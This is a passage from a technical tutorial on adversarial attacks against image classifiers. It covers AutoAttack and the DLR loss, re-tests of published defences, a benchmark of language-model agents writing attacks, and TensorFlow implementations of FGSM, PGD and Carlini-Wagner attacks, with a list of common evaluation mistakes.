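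Carlini and Wagner's difference between logits does not go through the softmax, but it still grows with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by another difference, which gives the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 4, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or about −0.33. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 gives −1,000/3,000, which is the same value. Adding a constant to all three doesn't change the loss either. If the attack changes the logits to 3, 4 and 1, the label is wrong and the loss is about 0.33. The loss is positive only when the classifier gives a wrong label.

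A targeted attack replaces max_{i≠y} z_i with the logit of the target class, z_t, and changes the denominator to z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2. With the original denominator, the loss would be −(z_y − z_t)/(z_y − z_t) whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third. This is always −1, so its gradient is zero.

Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left models with an average accuracy of 48.53%, more than 5 points lower than with cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner's loss was nearly as effective on average, at 49.46%, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

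### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack, with fixed settings for every model:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, in one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, in 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
- The targeted version of FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also with 100 steps for each of nine targets.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. It makes up to 5,000 queries and uses only the model's output scores.

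Nine targets cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10. On datasets with more classes, the attack uses the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because different attacks often succeed on different images and a defence that stops one attack may not stop another. The four include Square Attack, which does not use gradients, to test models with masked gradients.

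For models with random components, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step, as in EOT. They leave out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a slightly different random draw would make the attack fail.

### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. In all but one case, it found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

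The table shows Mądry and colleagues' two networks and four CIFAR-10 models from groups led by Carmon, Kim, Pang and Xiao. The CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255 (0.031 for Xiao's model) and the MNIST budget is 0.3.

| Model | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
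| Carmon | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Kim | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost three points, much less than many of its successors. Kim's model, for example, had seemed about ten points more robust than Mądry's but turned out to be about ten points less robust. Carmon's network, which used adversarial training with extra data, really was more robust than Mądry's.

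The results for Xiao's model show why the suite needs different kinds of attack. FAB did not fool the model on any extra images. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than all three gradient attacks, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Square Attack was also the best or joint best on all nine MNIST models. The threshold filters in Mądry's MNIST network probably explain Square Attack's result on that model.

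For one MNIST model, AutoAttack's upper bound on robust accuracy is known to be at most 0.64 percentage points above the true value. The model kept 93.96% accuracy under the attack, and its designers had proved that at least 93.32% of test images were safe.

### Fixed suites and adapted attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after studying the finished defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that broke thirteen recent defences whose designers had already tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. The paper concludes that researchers cannot automate adaptive attacks and have to fit them to each defence by hand.

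Pintor and colleagues provide a direct comparison on seven defences with known faults. They tested 100 images per model, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 models and 0.5 for MNIST ones. These are the accuracies left by the original type of evaluation, by two versions of Auto-PGD, and by an attack repaired for the particular defence:

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
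|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Ensemble with diverse members | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Set of detectors (one tested) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Rejection of unusual inputs | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| k-winners-take-all activations | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |

For the first four defences, the better version of Auto-PGD did about as well as the repaired attack. It was clearly worse on the last three, which have jagged, random or non-differentiable parts. Auto-PGD could not attack the JPEG defence directly, so it attacked the undefended network, and the resulting images were then tested on the defended one. The full suite might have done better on some of these three, since it also includes Square Attack and averages gradients for random defences. But the table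 supports the claim that a fixed attack can miss weaknesses that one designed for the defence exposes.

It also supports using a fixed suite. Adapted attacks depend on their designer's skill and effort, and defenders have little incentive to break their own work. In every row, a standard attack would have shown that the original figure was too high, or at least matched the best result. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is definitive. It runs the same way on every model, so its results are comparable. By contrast, a model that has faced a clever adapted attack may look worse than one that nobody has studied closely.

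### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, tests every model with AutoAttack and also accepts better attacks and additional adaptive evaluations. Its CIFAR-10 table lists the AutoAttack result next to the best known result and flags evaluations that may be unreliable. According to Pintor and colleagues, the flag appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than the gradient attacks do.

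Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces the CIFAR-10 ranking from about 2024. The top model, trained with 50 million extra synthetic images, had 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% accuracy on unaltered images. Its robust accuracy was 27 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, although newer entries may since have passed it. ImageNet is much harder. The one ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested under an ℓ∞ budget in 2020 had 27.6% robust accuracy at 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and 63.4% accuracy on unaltered images.

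*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but points out that it lists no ordinary models, so readers cannot see how much less accurate robust models are on unaltered images. The gap has narrowed in the most recent models but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

### AI agents that write attacks

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model with coding tools can do some of the expert work of building adaptive attacks. It includes 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simpler versions from a self-study course. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to produce adversarial versions of the images within a budget of 8/255, or 0.3 on MNIST. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its original value.

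The agent works through four tasks: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend this to a multi-step attack. The results, from March 2025, for three of the models tested on the 51 published defences were:

| Task completed | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the defence | 12 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable version | 9 | 12 | 22 |
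| FGSM | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| Multi-step attack | 5 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 defences. On the simpler versions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better instead, breaking 18 of 24 while the newer model broke 13. The gap between these simplified exercises and published code suggests that untidy research software causes much of the difficulty. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that do not exist in that version.

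Masked gradients were a separate obstacle. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that summed the input pixels. The code ran, but the gradient was useless. An agent that got past such errors could still fail at the last task because it did not recognise that its gradients did not point in a useful direction.

These scores are only weak evidence that such attacks can't be automated, because language models have improved greatly since March 2025. A successful attack also doesn't necessarily break the defence as published, because Carlini and colleagues simplified some implementations and may have used poor settings for others.

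### Reinforcement learning as a defence

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained classifiers by trial and error. The network picked a label and received a reward of 1 if the label was correct. Half the time, it picked at random to encourage exploration. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way had 88.50% accuracy on unaltered images and 55.77% under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 7.0. The same network with ordinary training had 90.74% and 5.00%.

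A budget of 7.0 allows an average change of about 32 grey levels in every value, and is 14 times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Croce and Hein used for CIFAR-10. Keeping 56% accuracy under that budget without adversarial training would be very surprising.

Zou and colleagues attribute the result to small gradients whose direction changes from one step to the next. They do not rule out gradient masking, and their explanation closely matches its definition. They acknowledge that the adversarial examples still exist and are only harder to find. Adversarial images made on the ordinary network reduced the new network's accuracy to 8.29%, which is 47 points lower than the white-box attack achieved at the same budget.

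Their ℓ∞ results give an even lower figure. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 3.5, well inside the ℓ2 budget of 7.0. PGD with this ℓ∞ budget reduced the network's accuracy to 4.18%. Its true accuracy within the ℓ2 budget is therefore at most 4.18%, and the reported 55.77% is more than 50 points too high.

AutoAttack also removed most of the apparent advantage. Under its cross-entropy attack, the new network's accuracy was 16.71% and the ordinary one's was 15.42%. The ℓ∞ PGD results at 8/255 were similar, at 15.76% and 13.35%.

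Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave better results. Under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255, the combination had 38.49% accuracy, compared with 25.08% for adversarial training alone, and it was also more accurate under AutoAttack. Transferred images lowered its accuracy under the ℓ2 budget from 48.63% to 22.56%, which shows that some gradient masking remained. The improvement may still be real, but both networks had trained only on FGSM images at 3/255, and Zou and colleagues leave attacks designed for their method to future work.

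## The fast gradient sign method in TensorFlow 2

FGSM takes about ten lines of code in TensorFlow 2. A mistake in almost any of them can make a network look more robust or more fragile than it is, often without raising an error.

### How TensorFlow records a gradient

TensorFlow 2 runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, so it needs a record of those operations to backpropagate afterwards. According to TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation*, `tf.GradientTape` records the operations that run inside its `with` block, then goes through them in reverse order to compute derivatives. If the block computes y = x² at x = 3, `tape.gradient(y, x)` returns 6.

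By default, the tape watches only trainable variables, such as the weights of a Keras network. An image is usually a plain tensor, so an attack has to call `tape.watch(x)` before it passes the image to the network. Otherwise `tape.gradient(loss, x)` returns `None`. The code in a Korean version of TensorFlow's FGSM tutorial, *FGSM을 이용한 적대적 샘플 생성*, leaves out this call. With a plain tensor as input, the code would get `None` and fail when taking the sign.

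The gradient has the same shape as the image, with one derivative for each pixel value. If the block computes several losses, `tape.gradient` returns the gradient of their sum. The tape releases its stored results after one call to `tape.gradient`, unless the programmer sets `persistent=True`, which uses more memory.

The gradient can also be `None` because the calculation passes through NumPy, a separate numerical library whose operations the tape does not record, or because the input is made of integers, which is how image files store pixels. `model.predict(x)` causes the same problem because it converts the outputs to NumPy arrays, so Keras advises calling `model(x)` whenever a program needs gradients. Some operations, such as `tf.image.adjust_contrast`, raise an error instead because TensorFlow has no gradient for them.

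TensorFlow can return zeros in place of `None`, but an attack should not use this option. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack would return the original image and the network would appear robust.

In TensorFlow 1, a program first built a graph of the whole computation, with a placeholder for the image, and computed nothing until it ran the graph in a session. The function `tf.gradients` added the derivatives to the graph as further operations. It needed no tape, because the graph already contained every step from the image to the loss. But even looking at one number required a session. In the Stack Overflow question *What exactly is Keras's CategoricalCrossentropy doing*, for example, the code calls `.eval(session=K.get_session())` to print a single loss.

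### The Labrador tutorial

TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* attacks one photograph of a Labrador retriever. The target is MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network with weights already trained on ImageNet. The code works as follows:

1. Convert the pixels from integers to 32-bit floating-point numbers, resize the photograph to 224 by 224, scale the values to between −1 and 1, and add a batch dimension, because the network expects a batch of images.
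2. Write the correct label as a one-hot vector, which has 1,000 entries, all zero except for a 1 at index 208, the Labrador class.
3. Inside a gradient tape, watch the image, run the network and compute the cross-entropy loss.
4. Take the sign of the gradient with respect to the image.
5. Multiply the signs by ε, add them to the image and clip the result to between −1 and 1.

The tutorial computes the signs once and uses them for all four values of ε. This is correct for FGSM, because the gradient at the original image does not depend on ε. The range from −1 to 1 covers 255 grey levels in two units, so one unit is 127.5 levels:

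| ε in the tutorial | Grey levels | ε on the 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 12.8 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 19.1 | 0.075 |

The first row is a useful check because it shows how the network labels the unaltered photograph. The perturbation in the last row is larger than the 16/255 budget common in ImageNet transfer tests.

If the label changes at ε = 0.01, the network has an adversarial example within about 1.3 grey levels of this photograph. A test on one image cannot show how often FGSM succeeds, or whether random noise of the same size would also have changed the label. It also cannot establish the tutorial's general claim that a larger ε makes the network easier to fool. The loss is not linear, so a label that changes at one ε can change back at a larger one.

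The new label also matters. In a similar demonstration by MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, FGSM changes a network's label for an image from "golden retriever", which is correct, to "Saluki". Both are dog breeds, and ImageNet has many breeds that a network might confuse without an attack.

### A function for batches of images

The version below takes pixel values from 0 to 1, so ε has the same meaning for every model. The first part puts the preprocessing inside the model:

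```python
import tensorflow as tf

base = tf.keras.applications.MobileNetV2(
    weights="imagenet", classifier_activation=None)
pixels = tf.keras.Input(shape=(224, 224, 3))
scaled = tf.keras.layers.Rescaling(scale=2.0, offset=-1.0)(pixels)
model = tf.keras.Model(pixels, base(scaled))
```

The code imports TensorFlow and loads MobileNetV2 without its final softmax, so the model returns logits. TensorFlow applies softmax by default. With pretrained weights, the only alternative is no activation, according to Posit's *application mobilenet v2*, the documentation for the R version. `Input` declares the shape of one image. `Rescaling` doubles each value and subtracts 1, which changes the range from 0 to 1 into −1 to 1. The last line joins the rescaling and MobileNetV2 into one model, so the gradient passes back through the rescaling automatically.

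The second part is the attack:

```python
loss_fn = tf.keras.losses.SparseCategoricalCrossentropy(
    from_logits=True, reduction="sum")

def fgsm(model, x, labels, eps, targeted=False):
    x = tf.cast(x, tf.float32)
    tf.debugging.assert_non_negative(x)
    tf.debugging.assert_less_equal(x, 1.0)
    with tf.GradientTape(watch_accessed_variables=False) as tape:
        tape.watch(x)
        loss = loss_fn(labels, model(x, training=False))
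    step = eps * tf.sign(tape.gradient(loss, x))
    if targeted:
        step = -step
    return tf.clip_by_value(x + step, 0.0, 1.0)
```

The loss is sparse categorical cross-entropy, which takes each label as an integer, such as 208, instead of a one-hot vector. With `from_logits=True`, Keras applies the softmax itself, and `reduction="sum"` adds up the losses in the batch. In inference mode, each image affects only its own loss, so summing gives each image the same gradient it would have alone. The default reduction, described in Keras' *Probabilistic losses*, divides the sum by the batch size, which leaves the gradient's signs unchanged unless a tiny value rounds to zero.

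The function takes the model, the images, their labels and ε, and the attack is untargeted by default. `tf.cast` converts the images to floating-point numbers. The two assertions stop the program if any pixel value is below 0 or above 1, which rejects most images on a −1 to 1 or 0 to 255 scale.

The next line opens the tape without tracking the weights, since the attack needs only the derivative with respect to the image. `tape.watch(x)` makes the tape track the images instead. The following line runs the model in inference mode and computes the loss.

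After the `with` block, the function takes the sign of the gradient and multiplies it by ε. For a targeted attack, `labels` holds the chosen wrong classes, and the function reverses the step to lower the loss for those classes. The final line adds the step to the images and enforces the box constraint.

The code requires TensorFlow as the Keras backend, which is the library that does the computing. TensorFlow is the default, but Keras can also run on JAX or PyTorch, and a TensorFlow tape does not record their operations.

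### Pixel-scale errors

An attack can look far too weak or far too strong if ε and the pixels are on different scales. If ε is 0.03 but the pixels run from 0 to 255, the attack moves each value by only 0.03 of a grey level, and accuracy stays the same as on clean images. If ε is 8 but the pixels run from 0 to 1, nearly every value becomes 0 or 1 and the original image is lost.

Clipping to the wrong range is harder to notice. If an image has values from −1 to 1, clipping it to [0, 1] turns everything darker than mid-grey into mid-grey. This may change the predicted label for reasons unrelated to the gradient. The same clipping error occurs at ε = 0, which is one reason to include that value in every test.

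Preprocessing varies between models. MobileNetV2's preprocessing function divides pixels on the 0 to 255 scale by 127.5 and subtracts 1. If it is applied by mistake to pixels from 0 to 1, all the values fall between −1 and about −0.992, so the network receives an almost black image and its accuracy is very poor even before an attack. According to *Output difference*, a post on Google's developer forum, EfficientNetV2 networks already contain a rescaling layer, so their preprocessing function returns images unchanged. These networks expect values from 0 to 255, so using one with the function above would require replacing the function's rescaling with multiplication by 255.

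Two checks catch most of these mistakes. Accuracy at ε = 0 should match the model's ordinary test accuracy, and the largest absolute difference between the altered and original images should not exceed ε, apart from a tiny rounding error.

### Losses computed from probabilities

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm unless it rounds to zero. Computing the loss from probabilities instead of logits can make the gradient zero much sooner. An early version of the Keras 3 code clips every probability to between 10⁻⁷ and 1 − 10⁻⁷ before taking its logarithm. Outside that range, changing the probability does not change the loss, so the gradient is exactly zero. With two classes, the correct class's probability passes the upper limit once its logit exceeds the other by about 16. A targeted attack has the same problem when the target class's probability is below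 10⁻⁷.

The Stack Overflow example shows the effect of the limit. One of its two predictions gives the correct class a probability of exactly 0, so the true cross-entropy is infinite. Keras reports an average of 8.059, which is half of −log(10⁻⁷) ≈ 16.118, because the other prediction is perfect and adds almost nothing.

When the probabilities come straight from Keras's own softmax, the same Keras code retrieves the logits and computes the loss from those. This safeguard would prevent the problem in the Labrador tutorial's code, even though the network returns probabilities. But any further operation, such as averaging the probabilities of two networks, produces a new tensor without the stored logits.

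The opposite mistake is to set `from_logits=True` for a model that already ends in a softmax. If Keras does not retrieve the real logits, it applies a second softmax to the probabilities. On a ten-class problem, a correct prediction with probability 1 then has a loss of 1.46 instead of 0. A simple test for all these faults is to count the zeros in the gradient. Some zeros are normal in a ReLU network, but if an image's gradient is entirely zero, the attack leaves the image unchanged.

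### Dropout and batch normalisation

Some layers behave differently in training mode than in inference mode. In training mode, dropout randomly sets some outputs to zero, so two calls on the same image give different logits. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's values using their mean and variance over the current batch, whereas in inference mode it uses averages stored during training. If an attack runs in training mode, one image's gradient therefore depends on the other images in the batch. Each call also updates the stored averages, so the model's clean accuracy can change during the test.

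The attack can fail completely on a batch of one image. When batch normalisation follows a fully connected layer, each unit's batch mean is its value for that one image, so subtracting the mean always leaves zero. If every path to the output passes through this layer, the network gives the same output for every image and the gradient is zero.

Passing `training=False` prevents these faults. Setting `model.trainable = False` only partly does the same job. It stops training from changing the weights and makes batch normalisation default to inference mode, but it doesn't affect dropout. As a quick check, `model(x, training=False)` and `model.predict(x)` should agree apart from rounding.

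### Wrong labels and altered files

An untargeted attack lowers the probability of whatever label it receives. If a data set numbers its classes from 1 and the network numbers them from 0, every label is off by one. The network already gives the supplied class a low probability, and the attack lowers it further while raising the probability of the class the network currently predicts. The attack can therefore make the network more confident in its correct answers. If accuracy rises or the mean loss for the correct label falls as ε increases, the label or the sign is probably wrong.

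You can test the sign of the step by calling `fgsm` with the correct labels and `targeted=True`, which should lower the loss on most images at a small ε. If it raises the loss, the step has the wrong sign.

The attack success rate will be too high if it includes images that the network misclassified before the attack. A rate above zero at ε = 0 is a sign of this error.

Saving the result can also undo the attack. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and Kurakin and colleagues found that it destroyed many adversarial examples. Resizing to a smaller size averages neighbouring pixels. If four neighbours change by +ε, −ε, +ε and −ε, their average does not change at all. It is safer to save at the network's input size in PNG format, which stores every grey level exactly. For one altered image without its batch dimension, the code is:

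```python
levels = tf.cast(tf.round(image * 255), tf.uint8)
tf.io.write_file("adversarial.png", tf.io.encode_png(levels))
```

Pixel values need rounding before they are converted to integers, because conversion alone drops the fraction and turns 12.9 into 12. After rounding, a perturbation of 1.3 grey levels, like the smallest in the Labrador tutorial, becomes a change of one or two levels, so most of it remains. The final test is to load the file and classify it again.

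### Measuring accuracy against ε

To turn the demonstration into a measurement, one can attack a whole test set at several values of ε and compare the results with random noise. The control below adds or subtracts ε at random for every pixel value:

```python
def random_signs(model, x, labels, eps):
    x = tf.cast(x, tf.float32)
    signs = tf.sign(tf.random.uniform(tf.shape(x), -1.0, 1.0))
    return tf.clip_by_value(x + eps * signs, 0.0, 1.0)

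def accuracy(model, data, attack, eps):
    correct, total = 0, 0
    for x, y in data:
        logits = model(attack(model, x, y, eps), training=False)
        hits = tf.argmax(logits, axis=1) == tf.cast(y, tf.int64)
        correct += int(tf.reduce_sum(tf.cast(hits, tf.int32)))
        total += len(y)
    return correct / total

for k in (0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16):
    eps = k / 255
    print(k, accuracy(model, test_data, fgsm, eps),
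          accuracy(model, test_data, random_signs, eps))
```

`test_data` supplies batches of images and integer labels. `random_signs` takes the same arguments as `fgsm` so that `accuracy` can run either, but it does not use the model or labels. For each batch, `accuracy` alters the images, chooses the class with the largest logit and counts the correct answers. It divides by the total number of images, including those the network mislabelled before the alteration, so the result is robust accuracy.

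At k = 0, both columns should equal the clean accuracy. At larger k, FGSM should lower accuracy much more than the noise does, because the noise mostly cancels out. If both lower it by similar amounts, the gradient isn't helping, perhaps because of one of the errors above or because the defence masks its gradients. If neither has much effect, ε may be on the wrong scale.

The random control is only approximately the same size as the FGSM perturbation, because FGSM does not change a value when its gradient is zero, and clipping reduces some changes in both methods. On MNIST, where most pixels are black, clipping removes about half of the random changes to the background. Printing the mean absolute change for each method shows whether the comparison is fair.

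The size of the test set matters too. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images and 16 points with ten.

### Two MNIST tutorials

Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, carries out this kind of measurement, without the noise control, in PyTorch, another machine-learning library. His network has two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and dropout, which he switches off with `model.eval()`. He attacks all 10,000 MNIST test images except those the network already mislabels, and reports these results:

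| ε | Grey levels | Accuracy | Share of originally correct images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.73% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 96.30% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 90.59% | 8.2% |
| 0.15 | 38.3 | 77.93% | 21.1% |
| 0.2 | 51 | 55.79% | 43.5% |
| 0.25 | 63.8 | 32.54% | 67.0% |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 16.54% | 83.2% |

The last column follows from his counts. He calculates accuracy by dividing the number of correct answers by all 10,000 images, so the images he skips count as errors.

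According to the tutorial's text, accuracy falls to 10%, the level of random guessing, somewhere between ε = 0.25 and 0.3, but the printed results never fall that low. A stronger attack could push accuracy well below 10%, because an attacker is trying to produce wrong answers rather than random ones. Inkawhich finds that the perturbations start to be visible at ε = 0.15, when the network still labels more than three quarters of the digits correctly.

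His code also handles two pixel scales correctly. The program subtracts 0.1307 from each pixel and divides the result by 0.3081 before passing the image to the network. It computes the gradient on this scale, converts the image back to the 0 to 1 scale, applies ε, clips, and converts the image again. Dividing by a positive constant does not change the sign of a derivative, so the FGSM step is the same whichever scale the gradient is computed on. An ℓ2 step on colour images could go wrong if each channel had a different constant, because that step also depends on the sizes of the gradient's components.

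PyImageSearch's *Adversarial attacks with FGSM (Fast Gradient Sign Method)* uses Keras and TensorFlow instead. It trains a small network, also with two convolutional layers, for ten epochs and reaches 98.77% test accuracy. It then attacks ten randomly chosen digits at ε = 0.1 and reports that the network mislabels all ten. At the same ε, FGSM fooled Inkawhich's network on only 8.2% of the digits it had labelled correctly, so the difference is not plausibly due to chance.

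The networks differ, and PyImageSearch's uses batch normalisation. The attacks also differ, because PyImageSearch classifies each altered image before clipping it and clips only the copy it displays. A black background pixel can therefore reach −0.1, a value that no image file can contain and that was absent from the training data. The displayed digit is not exactly the one the network misclassified, and the network might label it correctly. One could test this by clipping the image first and running the classifier again.

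PyImageSearch also uses a different loss, the mean squared error between the softmax probabilities and the one-hot label. With two classes and a small probability s on the wrong one, the derivative with respect to the correct logit has magnitude s for cross-entropy and about s² for squared error. If s is 10⁻⁴, the squared-error derivative is about 10⁻⁸. Taking the sign removes this difference in size, but the squared-error gradient will round to zero sooner on a very confident network. With more than two classes, the two losses can also weight the wrong classes differently and so produce gradients with different signs.

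The PyImageSearch code compares the network's prediction after the attack with the correct label, but doesn't check its prediction before the attack. At 98.77% accuracy, the network has about a 12% chance of misclassifying at least one of ten random digits without any attack. If the attack caused the errors on all ten digits, and the digits were a random sample, the success rate for that network and code would probably be above 74%, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

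## Multi-step attacks in Keras, and the attack libraries

PGD adds only a loop and a projection to the `fgsm` function, but the loop can introduce new errors. The attack has to stay within the budget at every step, treat each image in a batch separately and keep the best image it finds. The functions below use the same `model` and `loss_fn` as the FGSM code, so pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the model returns logits.

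### Projected gradient descent

```python
def margin(logits, labels):
    hot = tf.one_hot(labels, logits.shape[-1])
    own = tf.reduce_sum(hot * logits, axis=1)
    other = tf.reduce_max(logits - 1e9 * hot, axis=1)
    return other - own

@tf.function
def margin_and_gradient(model, x, labels):
    with tf.GradientTape(watch_accessed_variables=False) as tape:
        tape.watch(x)
        logits = model(x, training=False)
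        loss = loss_fn(labels, logits)
    return margin(logits, labels), tape.gradient(loss, x)

def pgd(model, x, labels, eps, alpha=None, steps=20, restarts=1):
    x = tf.cast(x, tf.float32)
    labels = tf.reshape(labels, [-1])
    alpha = eps / 4 if alpha is None else alpha
    low, high = tf.maximum(x - eps, 0.0), tf.minimum(x + eps, 1.0)
    best, best_margin = x, margin(model(x, training=False), labels)
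    for _ in range(restarts):
        adv = x + tf.random.uniform(tf.shape(x), -eps, eps)
        adv = tf.clip_by_value(adv, low, high)
        for _ in range(steps + 1):
            new_margin, grad = margin_and_gradient(model, adv, labels)
            better = new_margin > best_margin
            best = tf.where(better[:, None, None, None], adv, best)
            best_margin = tf.where(better, new_margin, best_margin)
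            adv = tf.clip_by_value(adv + alpha * tf.sign(grad), low, high)
    return best
```

`margin` subtracts the logit of the supplied class from the largest other logit, so the result is positive when the classifier predicts another class. Subtracting `1e9 * hot` keeps the supplied class's own logit from being picked as the largest.

`pgd` first flattens the labels, because Keras's CIFAR-10 loader returns them as a column. Without this line, `margin` would return ten numbers per CIFAR-10 image instead of one, and `tf.where` would raise an error. The earlier `accuracy` function needs the same line. Without it, TensorFlow would compare every prediction with every label and raise no error. `low` and `high` combine the budget with the valid pixel range, so one clip enforces both. Each restart begins at a random point between `low` and `high`.

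The inner loop measures the current image, keeps it if it is the best so far, and takes a sign step. It runs `steps + 1` times because the last image also needs measuring. The search includes the original image, so an image that the network already mislabels still counts as an error.

The function follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss but chooses the best image by its margin, because a correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. If the first of three classes is correct, probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give a loss of 0.92 and the correct label, while 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give a loss of 0.80 and a wrong label. A misclassified image always has a larger margin than a correctly classified one, so the function cannot discard a successful attack, whereas the four libraries that Pintor and colleagues examined did.

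For a targeted attack, `labels` holds the target classes, the step changes sign, and the function keeps the smallest margin instead of the largest.

### What tf.function compiles

The line `@tf.function` makes TensorFlow convert the function below it into a graph. On the first call, TensorFlow runs the Python code and records the tensor operations, a process called tracing. Later calls run the recorded graph instead of the Python code, which is usually faster when an attack repeats the same computation many times.

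TensorFlow traces the function again when it receives a tensor with a new shape or data type, or a new Python value. If a test set of 10,000 images comes in batches of 128, the last batch has 16 images and causes a second trace. So does passing a different model. The code above keeps ε and α outside the compiled function. If ε were passed in as a Python number, testing six values of ε would build six graphs. Passing it as a tensor avoids this.

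Python code inside a compiled function runs only during tracing. If the random start used NumPy there, TensorFlow would store the first set of random numbers and reuse it, so every restart would begin with the same noise. `tf.random.uniform` draws new numbers on each call. A Python loop over `range(20)` would put 20 copies of the network into the graph, while a loop over `tf.range(20)` can reuse one copy.

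The graph reads the model's current weights, so further training does not require a new trace. Changes to ordinary Python settings, such as a layer's dropout rate, do not affect the existing graph.

According to the Keras migration guide, Keras 3 turns on just-in-time compilation by default on a GPU, and some TensorFlow operations do not work with it. A defence with an unusual preprocessing layer may therefore fail in `model.predict` but run in the attack, which calls the model directly. The guide recommends setting `jit_compile=False` if this happens.

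### The ℓ2 version

An ℓ2 attack needs a different random start, step and projection. These lines replace the corresponding ones in `pgd`, for a positive ε:

```python
def length(v):
    return tf.sqrt(tf.reduce_sum(v ** 2, axis=[1, 2, 3], keepdims=True))

# Random start
noise = tf.random.normal(tf.shape(x))
adv = tf.clip_by_value(x + eps * noise / length(noise), 0.0, 1.0)

# Each step
step = alpha * tf.math.divide_no_nan(grad, length(grad))
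delta = tf.clip_by_norm(adv + step - x, eps, axes=[1, 2, 3])
adv = tf.clip_by_value(x + delta, 0.0, 1.0)
```

Before clipping, the random start lies at distance ε from the original image, in a random direction. A point drawn uniformly from the whole ℓ2 ball of radius ε would be almost as far away, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, the average distance would be 0.9997ε.

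`axis=[1, 2, 3]` sums the squares over height, width and colour, which gives each image's gradient its own length. Without it, `length` would return one number for the whole batch. Suppose two images have gradients of length 3 and 0.004. Their combined length is about 3, so the first image would move by about α and the second by about 0.0013α. The images with the smallest gradients are often those the network classifies most confidently, and they would look robust because the attack had barely moved them. The measured accuracy would also depend on how the test set was divided into batches.

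The projection also needs a separate length for each image, or all the images in a batch would share one perturbation budget. The sign step in the ℓ∞ version avoids both problems because it treats every pixel value separately.

Tiny gradients are also more of a problem for the ℓ2 step than for the sign step. In 32-bit arithmetic, squaring a number smaller in magnitude than about 10⁻²³ gives zero. If every entry of the gradient is that small, its computed length is zero and the attack takes no step, although the sign version could still use the gradient. Dividing the gradient by its largest absolute entry before computing the length avoids this.

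### The Carlini and Wagner attack

The core of the ℓ2 attack runs Adam for fixed values of c:

```python
def cw_l2(model, x, target, c, kappa=0.0, steps=1000, rate=0.01):
    x = tf.cast(x, tf.float32)
    w = tf.Variable(tf.atanh(0.999 * (2 * x - 1)))
    adam = tf.keras.optimizers.Adam(rate)
    best, best_dist = x, tf.fill([len(x)], float("inf"))
    for _ in range(steps):
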